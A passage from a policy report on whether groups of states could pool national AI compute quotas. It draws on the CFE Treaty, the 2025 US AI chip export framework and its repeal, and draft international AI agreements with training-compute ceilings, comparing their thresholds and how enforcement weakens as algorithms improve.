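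Russia wanted a limit on any alliance's combined total. Under such a rule, existing members might have had to give up tanks whenever a new member joined, and NATO would not accept that. Instead, the OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999) abolishes the groups by deleting their definition, removes the one-third limit, and gives every state a national ceiling.

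A state could still raise its ceiling if another state lowered its own, and the two no longer had to belong to the same group. But the agreement limited each state's increase in any five-year period to 40 tanks or 20 percent of its original ceiling, whichever was greater, up to a maximum of 150. Larger increases needed the consent of every party. With increases this slow, the parties had less need for a separate limit on one state's share.

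Two other rules in the agreement would be useful for compute. Each state also had a territorial ceiling, which counted all the tanks on its soil, whoever owned them. A similar rule would cap the compute located in a state that hosts a pooled facility, even if its partners owned most of the chips. The agreement also let a state move tanks from storage into active units if it gave up four tanks from its national ceiling for each extra active one. A compute treaty could likewise require every state that joined a bubble to give up part of its quota.

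Most of what NATO gave up was tanks it was allowed but did not have. Its members, including the three new ones, proposed national ceilings that added up to 19,096 tanks, which was 3,568 fewer than they were entitled to. But they had only 16,540 tanks between them. The United States offered to cut its limit from 4,006 to 1,812 when it had 846 tanks in Europe.

### The end of the CFE Treaty

The 1999 agreement never took effect. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, which Russia did not do, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Russia replied that it had done enough and complained that the Baltic states, by then members of NATO, were under no limits.

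Russia suspended its participation in 2007, stopped attending the treaty's consultative meetings in 2015 and withdrew on 7 November 2023, as Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia's withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023) reports. NATO's members froze their participation within hours, according to PBS's *NATO freezes Cold War-era treaty after Russia withdraws* (2023). In *The CFE Treaty Is Dead*, Simonet (2025) asks whether the treaty could at least inspire a ceasefire in Ukraine.

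NATO's governments said they could not go on complying while Russia did not. Rival powers that agreed to compute quotas could react the same way. If one of the largest powers left the agreement, the others would probably drop their own limits, and only the five neighbours' contract with one another would then limit the size of their model.

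## The US chip export caps of January 2025 and the EU's claim to count as one

The naval and tank limits were bargains between rivals, but the closest any government has come to national compute quotas was a rule that the United States imposed alone. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses American exports, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule capped the number of advanced AI chips that most countries could buy. Exporters had until 15 May to comply, but the Trump administration dropped the rule two days before that deadline.

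The United States could try to impose the caps because nearly all advanced AI chips depend on American technology. The rule covered chips made abroad with American software or tools as well as those made in the United States. No other government had agreed to the caps, and the Bureau intended to review them every year.

### Three groups of countries

The rule sorted countries into three groups, which commentators called tiers.

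- **First tier:** the United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based in these places could buy chips for use there without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions.
- **Second tier:** most of the world, including Poland, Switzerland, India and Brazil. Beyond small purchases, buyers needed a licence or a special certification. The Bureau would normally grant licences until the country reached its limit, and refuse them afterwards.
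- **Third tier:** Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia. The Bureau would normally refuse a licence.

### The national allocation and the ways around it

The Bureau measured chips by total processing performance (TPP). This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

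Each second-tier country could import a total of 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027. That is about 50,000 H100-equivalents, a figure that Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* also gives. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, that many chips deliver 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. Malta, with about half a million people, had the same allocation as India, with 1.4 billion. Chips imported before 2025 did not count toward the allocation.

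The United States could raise a country's allocation by up to 100 percent if its government gave assurances that it would protect the chips. The rule's list of countries that had given these assurances was empty on publication.

Buyers could also get chips without using the national allocation by becoming *certified* companies, which the rule calls validated end users. These companies had to meet strict requirements on security, reporting and ties to China. A company based in the first tier could apply for universal certification, which let it build data centres in most of the world. A company based in the first or second tier could apply for national certification, which covered one country at a time.

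| Route into a second-tier country | Limit | H100-equivalents | Counted against the host country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small purchases without a licence | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 | No |
| Ordinary licence | 790 million TPP per country | 50,000 | Yes |
| Ordinary licence, with full government assurances | 1.58 billion TPP per country | 100,000 | Yes |
| National certification | 633 million TPP per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
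| Universal certification | 7% of the company's computing power in any one country, 25% in all second-tier countries | Depends on the company | No |

Suppose a French company with universal certification owned 2 million H100-equivalents. It could place up to 500,000 of them in second-tier countries but no more than 140,000 in any one, so it would need at least four countries to place all 500,000. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the aim as helping trusted companies expand quickly while "keeping frontier training at home".

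The national allocation therefore limited only uncertified buyers. Poland could have hosted several times its 50,000 chips if certified companies had owned the rest. That would have given Polish users more computing power, but foreign companies might have controlled most of it.

The rule also contained something close to a training ceiling. Without the Bureau's permission, a certified company could not train a model using 10²⁶ or more operations in a second-tier country, or rent out its machines for that purpose to a customer based in one. The ban applied to training "in whole or in part", so a company could not escape it by doing some of the work elsewhere. The count of operations included later training such as fine-tuning. Models with published weights were exempt, as were models no more capable than the best of these, so the ceiling would have risen as open models improved.

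The rule did not explicitly ban ordinary licence holders from such training, but it controlled the weights of the resulting model. The Bureau would normally refuse permission to transfer those weights to anyone based in a second-tier country.

### Could countries have combined their allocations?

The rule did not expressly forbid countries to merge, lend or trade their allocations, but it had no procedure for doing so, and the accounting ruled it out in practice. Exporters had to apply separately for each country, and the Bureau of Industry and Security added up the processing power it had licensed to each destination. The Bureau's guidance, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, confirms that licensed chips would count against the host country's allocation.

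Joint ownership did not change this count. If the five neighbours were second-tier countries and built one data centre together under ordinary licences, they could install only the host's allocation of 50,000 chips. The other four allocations, totalling 200,000 chips, could not be used there. Each neighbour could instead fill its own allocation at home and link its data centre to the others by network. The rule did not prohibit this, though the Bureau could have attached conditions to the licences.

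The rule did provide for shared ownership of nationally certified data centres. The owners could apply jointly, and their chips would count against no country's allocation. The limit applied to each certified user in each country, which suggests that joint owners would have shared one allowance. That allowance would have been 320,000 chips in 2027, more than the 250,000 the five could have reached by merging their national allocations. But they would have had to accept American inspection and the limit of 10²⁶ operations, which 320,000 H100s could reach in about nine days.

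(The model in the original example, at 10²⁵ FLOP, would have needed none of this. A single buyer could have trained it in under six months with the 1,700 H100s that needed no licence.)

A compute treaty could permit or prevent bubbles in the same indirect way. If it counts chips by location, a joint facility uses up the host's quota and leaves its partners' quotas unused. If it counts them by owner, each partner can use its own quota for its share of the chips, without an article on joint fulfilment.

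### The EU's objection

Ten EU members were in the first tier. The other 17 were in the second: all 11 formerly communist members, plus Austria, Cyprus, Greece, Luxembourg, Malta and Portugal. Fourteen of the 17 are members of NATO, including Poland, which spent a larger share of its national income on defence in 2024 than any other NATO country. Ireland was in the first tier, although it is not a NATO member.

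The European Commission objected on the day the United States announced the rule. Its vice-president for technology and its trade commissioner argued in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* that it was in America's interest for the EU to buy chips "without limitations", and that the EU was an economic opportunity, "not a security risk". DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for technology companies, complained that the rule treated EU members and NATO allies unequally. In February, members of the European Parliament told the Commission that the rule divided the single market and endangered the EU's common approach to AI, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025).

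The terms of the rule support them. A German company that bought chips without a licence had to promise not to pass them to a Polish company, or to anyone in Poland, without American permission, even though goods normally move from Germany to Poland without customs checks. A French company could rent enough of the German company's machines to train a model above 10²⁶ operations, but a Polish company could not.

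The rule was unclear about companies that operated in both tiers. Under one clause, the Bureau would normally approve chips going to Germany. Another applied the national allocations to companies based in the second tier, wherever they wanted to use the chips. A Polish company with a data centre in Germany came under both clauses, and Germany had no allocation to count the company's chips against. This mattered because the EU was planning computing facilities for several members to share.

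However, the EU was not asking for a bubble, which needs a quota from each member. The ten first-tier members had no cap, so merging them with the other 17 would have removed the limit instead of sharing it out. Counting as one would have helped the EU only if all 27 members entered the first tier. As a single second-tier country, it would have had one allocation of 50,000 chips, while its 17 second-tier members had 850,000 between them.

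Under Kyoto, the EU shared responsibility for its members' excess emissions in return for a joint target. The equivalent here would have been for the EU to answer to the United States for chips that leaked out of any member state. Offering this would have been a better argument for equal treatment than the unity of the single market, because free movement of goods can also justify stricter limits. If chips can cross the EU unnoticed, a seller to any member has to worry about the one with the weakest controls.

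### Why the United States judged states separately

A country could enter the first tier only if its government had measures against the diversion of advanced technology and its companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the shared security and foreign-policy interests of the United States and its allies. The Bureau worried about smuggling because Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in other countries to buy controlled chips. The rule lists the countries that met both conditions but contains no assessment of those that did not.

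Sources quoted by DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, guessed that some of the 17 had pro-Russian leaders or were close enough to unfriendly countries to serve as intermediaries. The guess about pro-Russian leaders might fit Hungary, but it hardly fits Poland or Lithuania.

Judging EU members one by one had some legal basis. They share a list of sensitive goods, but national authorities issue most export licences and prosecute smugglers, and some do this better than others. Still, the national caps did little to stop a smuggler from buying a few hundred chips in Germany and driving them across the border. They were better suited to preventing large clusters, which are hard to hide.

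Preventing large clusters was also a reason not to let countries combine allocations. The Bureau set the caps for nationally certified companies at its estimate of the size of a leading training cluster about 12 months earlier. The cap for early 2027 was about 2.7 times the cap for early 2026. If leading clusters kept growing at that rate, the largest in early 2027 would contain roughly 850,000 H100-equivalents. The combined allocations of the 17 EU members equal that number. A merger could therefore have put a cluster of frontier size in a country that the rule was meant to keep a year behind. The five neighbours would have had only 250,000 chips, far too few for a cluster of that size.

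The Bureau therefore had a coherent reason to refuse a large merger but a much weaker reason to refuse a small one. Limiting the size of each cluster would have distinguished between them more precisely than counting each country separately.

### The repeal and what replaced it

On 13 May 2025 the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officers to ignore it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Chip companies and American allies had protested against the rule. The Bureau did not formally repeal it for another 18 months, so exporters could not be sure which parts still reflected official policy. Earlier controls on China and other embargoed countries stayed in force.

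The Trump administration then moved towards judging individual sales. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* set conditions for licensing exports of some advanced chips to China. The exporter had to certify, among other things, that American customers had enough of the product and that the buyer had adequate security. An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test the chips. Reports later suggested that the national caps might return. The Commerce Department denied this but confirmed that it was working on new export rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

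A rule of 19 November 2026 formally repealed the national allocations, the company caps and the controls on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), exporters again need licences for the countries covered before 2025. They now also need them for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the buyer is American. The Bureau chose these five because of the risk that chips would be diverted. Poland is in neither group, so ordinary sales there need no licence and face no national cap.

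The new rule also restricts remote access. An exporter anywhere needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100-equivalents, to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the restriction is meant to stop buyers from using machines in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments. Data centres already providing this much computing power have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a licence. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

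As of December 2026 the United States therefore sets no national totals that a group of countries could merge. But the November rule closes one gap in its predecessor by counting "linked data centers" together, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A compute treaty with a similar definition could treat five networked national data centres as one facility and apply a single training ceiling to them. That definition alone would not cover states that take turns training the same model.

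## What draft AI agreements would let a group of states do

The American rule gave each country its own allocation of chips. Most of the international agreements that researchers have drafted since 2023 instead cap each training run and set no total for any state, so a group of states would have no quotas to combine. Because the drafters had single states in mind, most of what follows about groups is inferred from their general rules.

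### A ceiling on every run

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to make it safe. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and other states would join them.

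| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Running a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a monitored facility |

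Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

The five neighbours' model, at 10²⁵ FLOP, is ten times this ceiling. A single run that used even one neighbour's full quota of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would exceed it, so pooling can't help them.

They could easily share a building, though. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each party would have to move its larger clusters into declared facilities that inspectors can reach. The coalition's technical body could ask a party to use fewer sites. Chip owners would keep ownership of their chips and could use them remotely. Parties could also send chips to one another with 14 days' notice, and the technical body would normally approve. So the five could apparently put all their chips in one data centre in one country, and inspectors would probably welcome that. Each could then train its own models there, up to 10²⁴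 FLOP apiece.

One rule deals directly with combining compute. Clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents can stay outside the monitored facilities, provided nobody networks them into a larger cluster or moves them between sites to avoid monitoring. So five states with 16 unmonitored H100-equivalents each could not link them into a cluster of 80.

The limit on further training would also restrict states that take turns training one model. Suppose the first neighbour trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and hands over the weights. If each of the other four adds the permitted 10²³, the total reaches 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a gain of 40 percent instead of the fivefold gain they wanted. Read literally, the limit applies to each run separately, so they could add more compute in further rounds. But each run would exceed 10²² FLOP and need the inspectors' approval.

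MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a short account of the draft, lists distributed training among the research areas the agreement would restrict. This would be another obstacle for states that wanted to link data centres in different countries.

The draft is weaker on shared responsibility. A party may not conduct a training run above the ceiling or permit one within its jurisdiction. The naval treaty of 1922 also covered ships built *for* a power, but the draft's rule on training does not cover runs conducted for a party. If the neighbours broke the ceiling together, the host would clearly be in breach, but a partner that had only paid for the run could argue that it had not conducted it.

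### Who could authorise a larger run

Scher and colleagues would let the technical body authorise runs above 10²⁴ FLOP as exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. Any member of the Executive Council could veto the decision, and at first the only members would be the United States and China. In May 2026, MIRI described the same thresholds and the same requirement for a unanimous Council. Five small states that wanted to train a large medical model together could ask for an exception, and the Council could invite them to its discussions, but they would have no vote.

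An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gave other states much more influence. It let two thirds of the Executive Council authorise exceptions. The draft is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In a talk on the proposal shortly before the book came out, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, the speaker warned that the text might change in a forthcoming paper. Scher and colleagues' paper followed in November 2025 without the two-thirds rule.

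| | Draft on the book's website | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones | The United States and China at first |
| Exceptions above 10²⁴ FLOP | Two thirds of the Council must agree | The technical body decides, and either power can veto |
| Runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Go ahead if the agency has not replied or asked for more time within 30 days | Need written approval from both powers' inspectors |
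| Lasting changes to the ceiling | A simple majority of the Council can approve them | Both powers must agree |

If the two-thirds rule counts all 15 seats, an exception needs ten votes. The ten elected members could grant one even if all five permanent members objected, since blocking it takes six votes. This gives a coalition of smaller states an opportunity to obtain an exception, although the Director-General would still have to consider the activity safe.

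The earlier draft also seems to contain a mistake. An exception for one project needs two thirds of the Council, but the Council can change the ceiling for everyone by a simple majority of those voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to change the ceiling. A coalition that had failed to get an exception might therefore find it easier to get the ceiling raised for the whole world, although the treaty's secretariat would have to propose the change first.

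Both versions give outsiders the power of approval that the EU avoided at Kyoto, but they differ in who holds it. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement will be more flexible if fewer parties have to consent to changes, and that no agreement can work without the United States and China. Both points are reasonable, but a small state would be agreeing to a ceiling that only the two largest AI powers could lift, and they could lift it for a project of their own.

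### One joint body above the ceiling

An older idea would have allowed a single exception for everybody. In October 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most mental tasks. The consortium would develop AI above a set amount of compute on behalf of its members, and governments would forbid everyone else to do so. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper from the same month, would have MAGIC enforce a global compute cap. It also calls for a "national compute cap" in the United States and the United Kingdom, which appears to mean a limit that each government imposes on AI developers at home, as a first step towards the global cap, rather than a quota.

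The treaty that Miotti drafted soon afterwards, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), does not contain the exemption. It bans the development, possession, transfer and use of models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and requires regulation from 10²¹. Partners in a joint project therefore could not keep copies of a forbidden model that somebody else had trained. The treaty mentions groups of states only to confirm that they may adopt additional rules.

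Miotti's treaty commits governments to negotiate over an international agency that would enforce the ban, study very powerful AI and adjust the thresholds. The agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Until then, it would presumably have to stay below the ceiling itself, since every party must prohibit work above it. The agency would therefore judge whether its own methods were safe enough to use. It would be better for a separate body to decide this, because researchers who have spent years preparing to build something are poorly placed to decide that nobody should build it.

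Critics of an exempt consortium argued that a training run is equally dangerous whoever carries it out. If crossing the ceiling is safe, states will want to do it for their own projects. If it isn't, an international laboratory could lose control of its model just as a company could. The critics also thought a ban with no exceptions would be easier to defend in public than one that exempts a privileged group. Scher and colleagues reject joint development for now on similar grounds. They say that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values.

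The case for a joint project depends mostly on what would happen without one. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* compares it with private development under regulation. A joint project is more likely to have a monopoly, which could reduce racing and leave more time to deal with misalignment, where AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. Government involvement could also improve security. But centralisation could concentrate power and slow innovation. The paper tentatively considers a joint project the best feasible option but raises concerns about bureaucracy and poor decisions.

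A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose that each project to build superintelligence has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. With five rival projects, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent

The risk is 10 percent with a single project, and probably less if the project can take its time. It is zero under an effective ban, for as long as the ban lasts. The exempt consortium is therefore much safer than a race and more dangerous than a ban that works. The case for or against it depends on whether a complete ban would hold. Scher and colleagues leave room for a joint project later, listing a cautious, globally monitored one among the possible conditions for ending their halt.

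None of this helps the five neighbours. The argument for an exemption is that only one project would be above the ceiling, but each coalition given the same exemption would add another.

### National caps that grow fourfold a year

Of the proposals discussed here, Plan A is the closest to a system of national quotas. It is the policy recommended in *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026 with Larsen and Dean among its six authors. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a story about the future, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Companies in the story have to publish all their AI research, which lets dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders.

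In the story, a group of countries called the Consortium also limits growth in the production of computing power and robots to a factor of four each year. By 2032 the American cap is 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots. Companies need permits, which become so scarce that one robot permit costs about $200,000. Governments auction the permits and pay the proceeds to their citizens, according to the blog summary *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan might also need tradable permits for consumer chips if production of those chips were on track to roughly double, unless manufacturers redesigned them so that they could not train AI.

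These caps are far too high to limit the size of a training run. If the United States used all 5 billion H100-equivalents for 90 days at 40 percent of peak speed, it could train a model with about 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP, millions of times more than Scher and colleagues would allow. Plan A controls capability by other means, including monitored data centres and bans on training practices that governments agree are unsafe. The production caps are meant to slow the economic and military upheaval.

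A merger under such caps would mainly save time. Suppose that five countries have equal caps, each growing fourfold a year, and combine them. Any one of them would reach the same level alone after

log 5 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.16 years

or about 14 months. Two equal countries would gain six months. This makes a refusal easier to accept than under fixed quotas, because a small state only has to wait. But the largest states' caps would be growing just as fast, so it would never catch up.

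Whether countries would need to ask to combine their quotas depends on where a permit is valid. If a company could use a permit only in the country that issued it, a joint data centre would count against the host's cap, as under the American rule of 2025. If permits were valid everywhere, the five could buy them in all their countries and use them at one site, creating a bubble without anyone's approval. A rich company could do the same in fifty countries.

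The first difficulty would be dividing the total. Critics of Plan A, discussing limits on robots, see no obvious formula that would suit both the United States and China. China has more robots, and a limit per person would narrow its lead, while Americans would object to limits based on existing numbers.

The positions are reversed for compute. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), which proposes joint AI development by smaller powers without a cap, puts the American share of global AI computing capacity at about 75 percent. Caps based on existing capacity would preserve that lead, while equal caps per person would give China about four times as much as the United States. The two governments might trade a concession on robots for one on compute, but that would not produce a principle that other countries could apply to themselves, and the Kyoto negotiators never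 found one either.

Smaller states might have little say in the result. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes a passage in which the world bans training practices that most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe. The essay argues that this only gives powerful states better information before they use force or pressure. In the discussion of the essay, one participant doubts that any democracy except the United States would have real influence, because China would not accept being outvoted. If so, pooling might be more useful to small states for bargaining than for training. Five countries that negotiated as one would at least have a larger combined cap to offer or withhold.

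### One total and many buyers

Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, suggested in February 2026 that regulators could do without national quotas. A regulator would decide which training runs are "high-stakes", set one total for the compute they may use in a given period, and auction permits to developers. Developers could then trade them. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, so that

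permits needed = training compute × risk multiplier

Suppose that two developers each want to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. One has strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8, so it needs permits for 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The other has weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5, so it needs permits for 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (These figures are illustrative, as Christoph gives none.) The second developer can save money on permits by strengthening its safeguards, which is what the scheme is meant to encourage.

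The multiplier would also make the total a limit on estimated risk rather than on compute. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.8, permits for 10²⁶ FLOP would cover 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP of actual training. The risk estimate would only be as accurate as the evaluations.

Under this scheme, any group of states could pool its compute by setting up a company and buying permits. Anyone else could buy permits too, and a single buyer could acquire all of them and use them for one enormous run. A higher multiplier would make such a run more expensive but would not prevent it. To prevent it, the scheme would also need a training ceiling or a multiplier that rises steeply with the size of the run.

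Christoph warns that developers might split up their work to stay below the permit threshold. If the threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP, the five neighbours could take turns training one model and claim that none of their runs was high-stakes, unless the regulator counted the runs together. Christoph proposes random audits with escalating penalties instead of constant monitoring. These could work for companies that expect to be in business for decades, but they are a weak defence against governments that only need to evade them once.

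Small states might care more about the auction money, some of which Christoph would spend on AI infrastructure and auditors in countries that lack them. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, would instead use permits to reward efficient use of compute, because its cost has pushed academics and smaller companies to the margins. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, include state-issued compute permits in a survey of ways to share the income from AI. They conclude that the most likely way to reduce inequality permanently is to spread the returns on capital, for instance through a basic income funded by capital taxes. A state that mainly wants a share of the money from AI has less reason to pool its quota than one that wants a model under its own control.

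### The thresholds compared

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) classify the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international agreements. Only four specify thresholds, because the others deal mainly with verification. The four are Scher and colleagues' draft and three proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table also includes Miotti's 2023 treaty. Its last column gives the largest permitted processing speed, converted at 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100.

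| Proposal | Licence, monitoring or regulation from (FLOP) | Ban above (FLOP) | Ban above (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10²¹ | 10²⁴ | None |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 10²⁴ | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None | 10²⁵ | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 100,000 |

The compute limits above which training is banned differ by a factor of 1,000. The neighbours' model of 10²⁵ FLOP would be illegal under the first two proposals, exactly at the limit of the third, and at the point where developers need a licence under the last two. A model of that size is not exceptional by current standards, since about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, according to MIRI. Combining quotas would therefore make little difference under a low limit, because the larger models it would make possible would be banned anyway.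 Under a high limit, a coalition could train a model that no member could train alone.

Limits on processing speed matter more for pooled facilities than the FLOP figures suggest. Under the limit in *A Narrow Path*, 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would take almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so the speed limit would stop a large run long before the ban on total compute did. Under the limit in *Keep the Future Human*, 100,000 H100s, the same run would take between nine and ten months. If such a limit covers all chips that work together, wherever they are, five states could not exceed it by linking their data centres. If it applies to each site separately, they could reach five times the limit.

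The compute threshold for Miotti's proposed ban rose from 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023 to 10²⁷ FLOP in *A Narrow Path*, although the expectation in the 2023 draft treaty was that thresholds would have to fall.

### Why a fixed ceiling weakens

How quickly thresholds have to fall depends on how quickly algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate from 2024 of a threefold gain each year, the lowest of the rates that Barnett cites. At that rate, a run of C operations carried out *t* years from now is worth

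C × 3ᵗ

operations with today's methods. The table applies this to a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Years from now | What a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be worth today | Ceiling that would keep capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² |

After about two years, any one of the five neighbours could legally train the equivalent of the 10²⁵ FLOP model that the ceiling now forbids them to train together. If the coalition lowered the ceiling to prevent this, it would fall to 10²² FLOP, the current threshold for monitoring, in just over four years. The limit on unmonitored clusters would shrink from 16 chips to about two after two years, and ordinary consumer computers would eventually become a concern.

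Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. A discovery like that could make a ceiling obsolete before a yearly conference, such as the one in Miotti's treaty, next met. Scher and colleagues' draft would let the Director-General lower the ceiling immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

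Scher and colleagues' main answer to more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI is to have the agreement forbid research on them. Inspectors would check that monitored runs used only approved techniques. Scher and colleagues admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but without them the coalition would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how enforcement changes as the groups get smaller. Inspectors can still watch chips they know about, and a few companies make nearly all new ones, but finding hidden chips becomes the problem. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by its cooling equipment. One with 1,000 can pass for a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. They estimate that on the order of a million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced so far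 have no known owner.

If algorithms improve threefold a year, a secret project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 3,300 next year and 1,100 the year after. A group of states could get below the detectable size sooner by dividing the chips among themselves. Five states with 2,000 hidden chips each would have enough for the project now, if they could train one model across all five sites. Research on training over slow connections makes that easier, which helps explain why Scher and colleagues want to restrict such research. An agreement that never allows open pooling may push some states towards hidden projects of this kind.

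## Plans for a shared training facility among smaller states

Smaller states can pool their compute without waiting for a treaty. The EU already shares supercomputers among its members, and several researchers have proposed that mid-sized countries train an advanced model together. These plans involve no quotas, but they suggest what such states want from a shared facility and what it would cost.

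### Who has the compute

Twenty-nine researchers, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* in November 2025. They put the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the EU's at 5 percent. They count the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six members of the G7 combined. The counts come from the research group Epoch AI's database of large clusters, so they probably miss some machines.

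The gap in computing power was still very wide in mid-2026. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon and Anthropic cluster in New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known major cluster in operation. The biggest American technology companies were on course to spend about $670 billion on new clusters that year.

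### A joint project for "bridge powers"

The *Blueprint* is addressed to "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent, data and compute but not enough to keep up with the frontier alone. It does not list these countries, though most of the machines it relies on are European.

The argument for pooling is that training a model costs the same whether it will serve one country or twenty, so countries that share this cost can afford a much larger model than any could alone. Running the finished model costs more as more people use it, so each country can pay for its own users. The table gives the researchers' projections in billions of dollars.

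| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Most expensive cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

These prices cover one run and one cluster, without salaries. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier needs many runs and experiments. The projections also assume that the cost of the leading run grows 2.4-fold a year. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, says the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the leading run of 2028 would cost about $21 billion.

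Member governments would oversee the project, but appointed managers would run it, because the need for consensus has slowed some earlier international ventures. The project would have a few core facilities, fewer than the number of members. Each member could contribute money, machines, data or staff, and its rights to use the results could depend on how much it gave. This idea comes from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose members pay in proportion to their means.

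The plans leave open who would control the finished models. The founding members could license them, let a central body run them and give members access, release them to everyone, or combine these options. For a compute bubble, this choice may matter more than how machine time is divided. If each member holds a copy of the weights, it has little to lose by breaking the rules once training is over. If a central body keeps the weights, a member that breaks the rules can still lose access.

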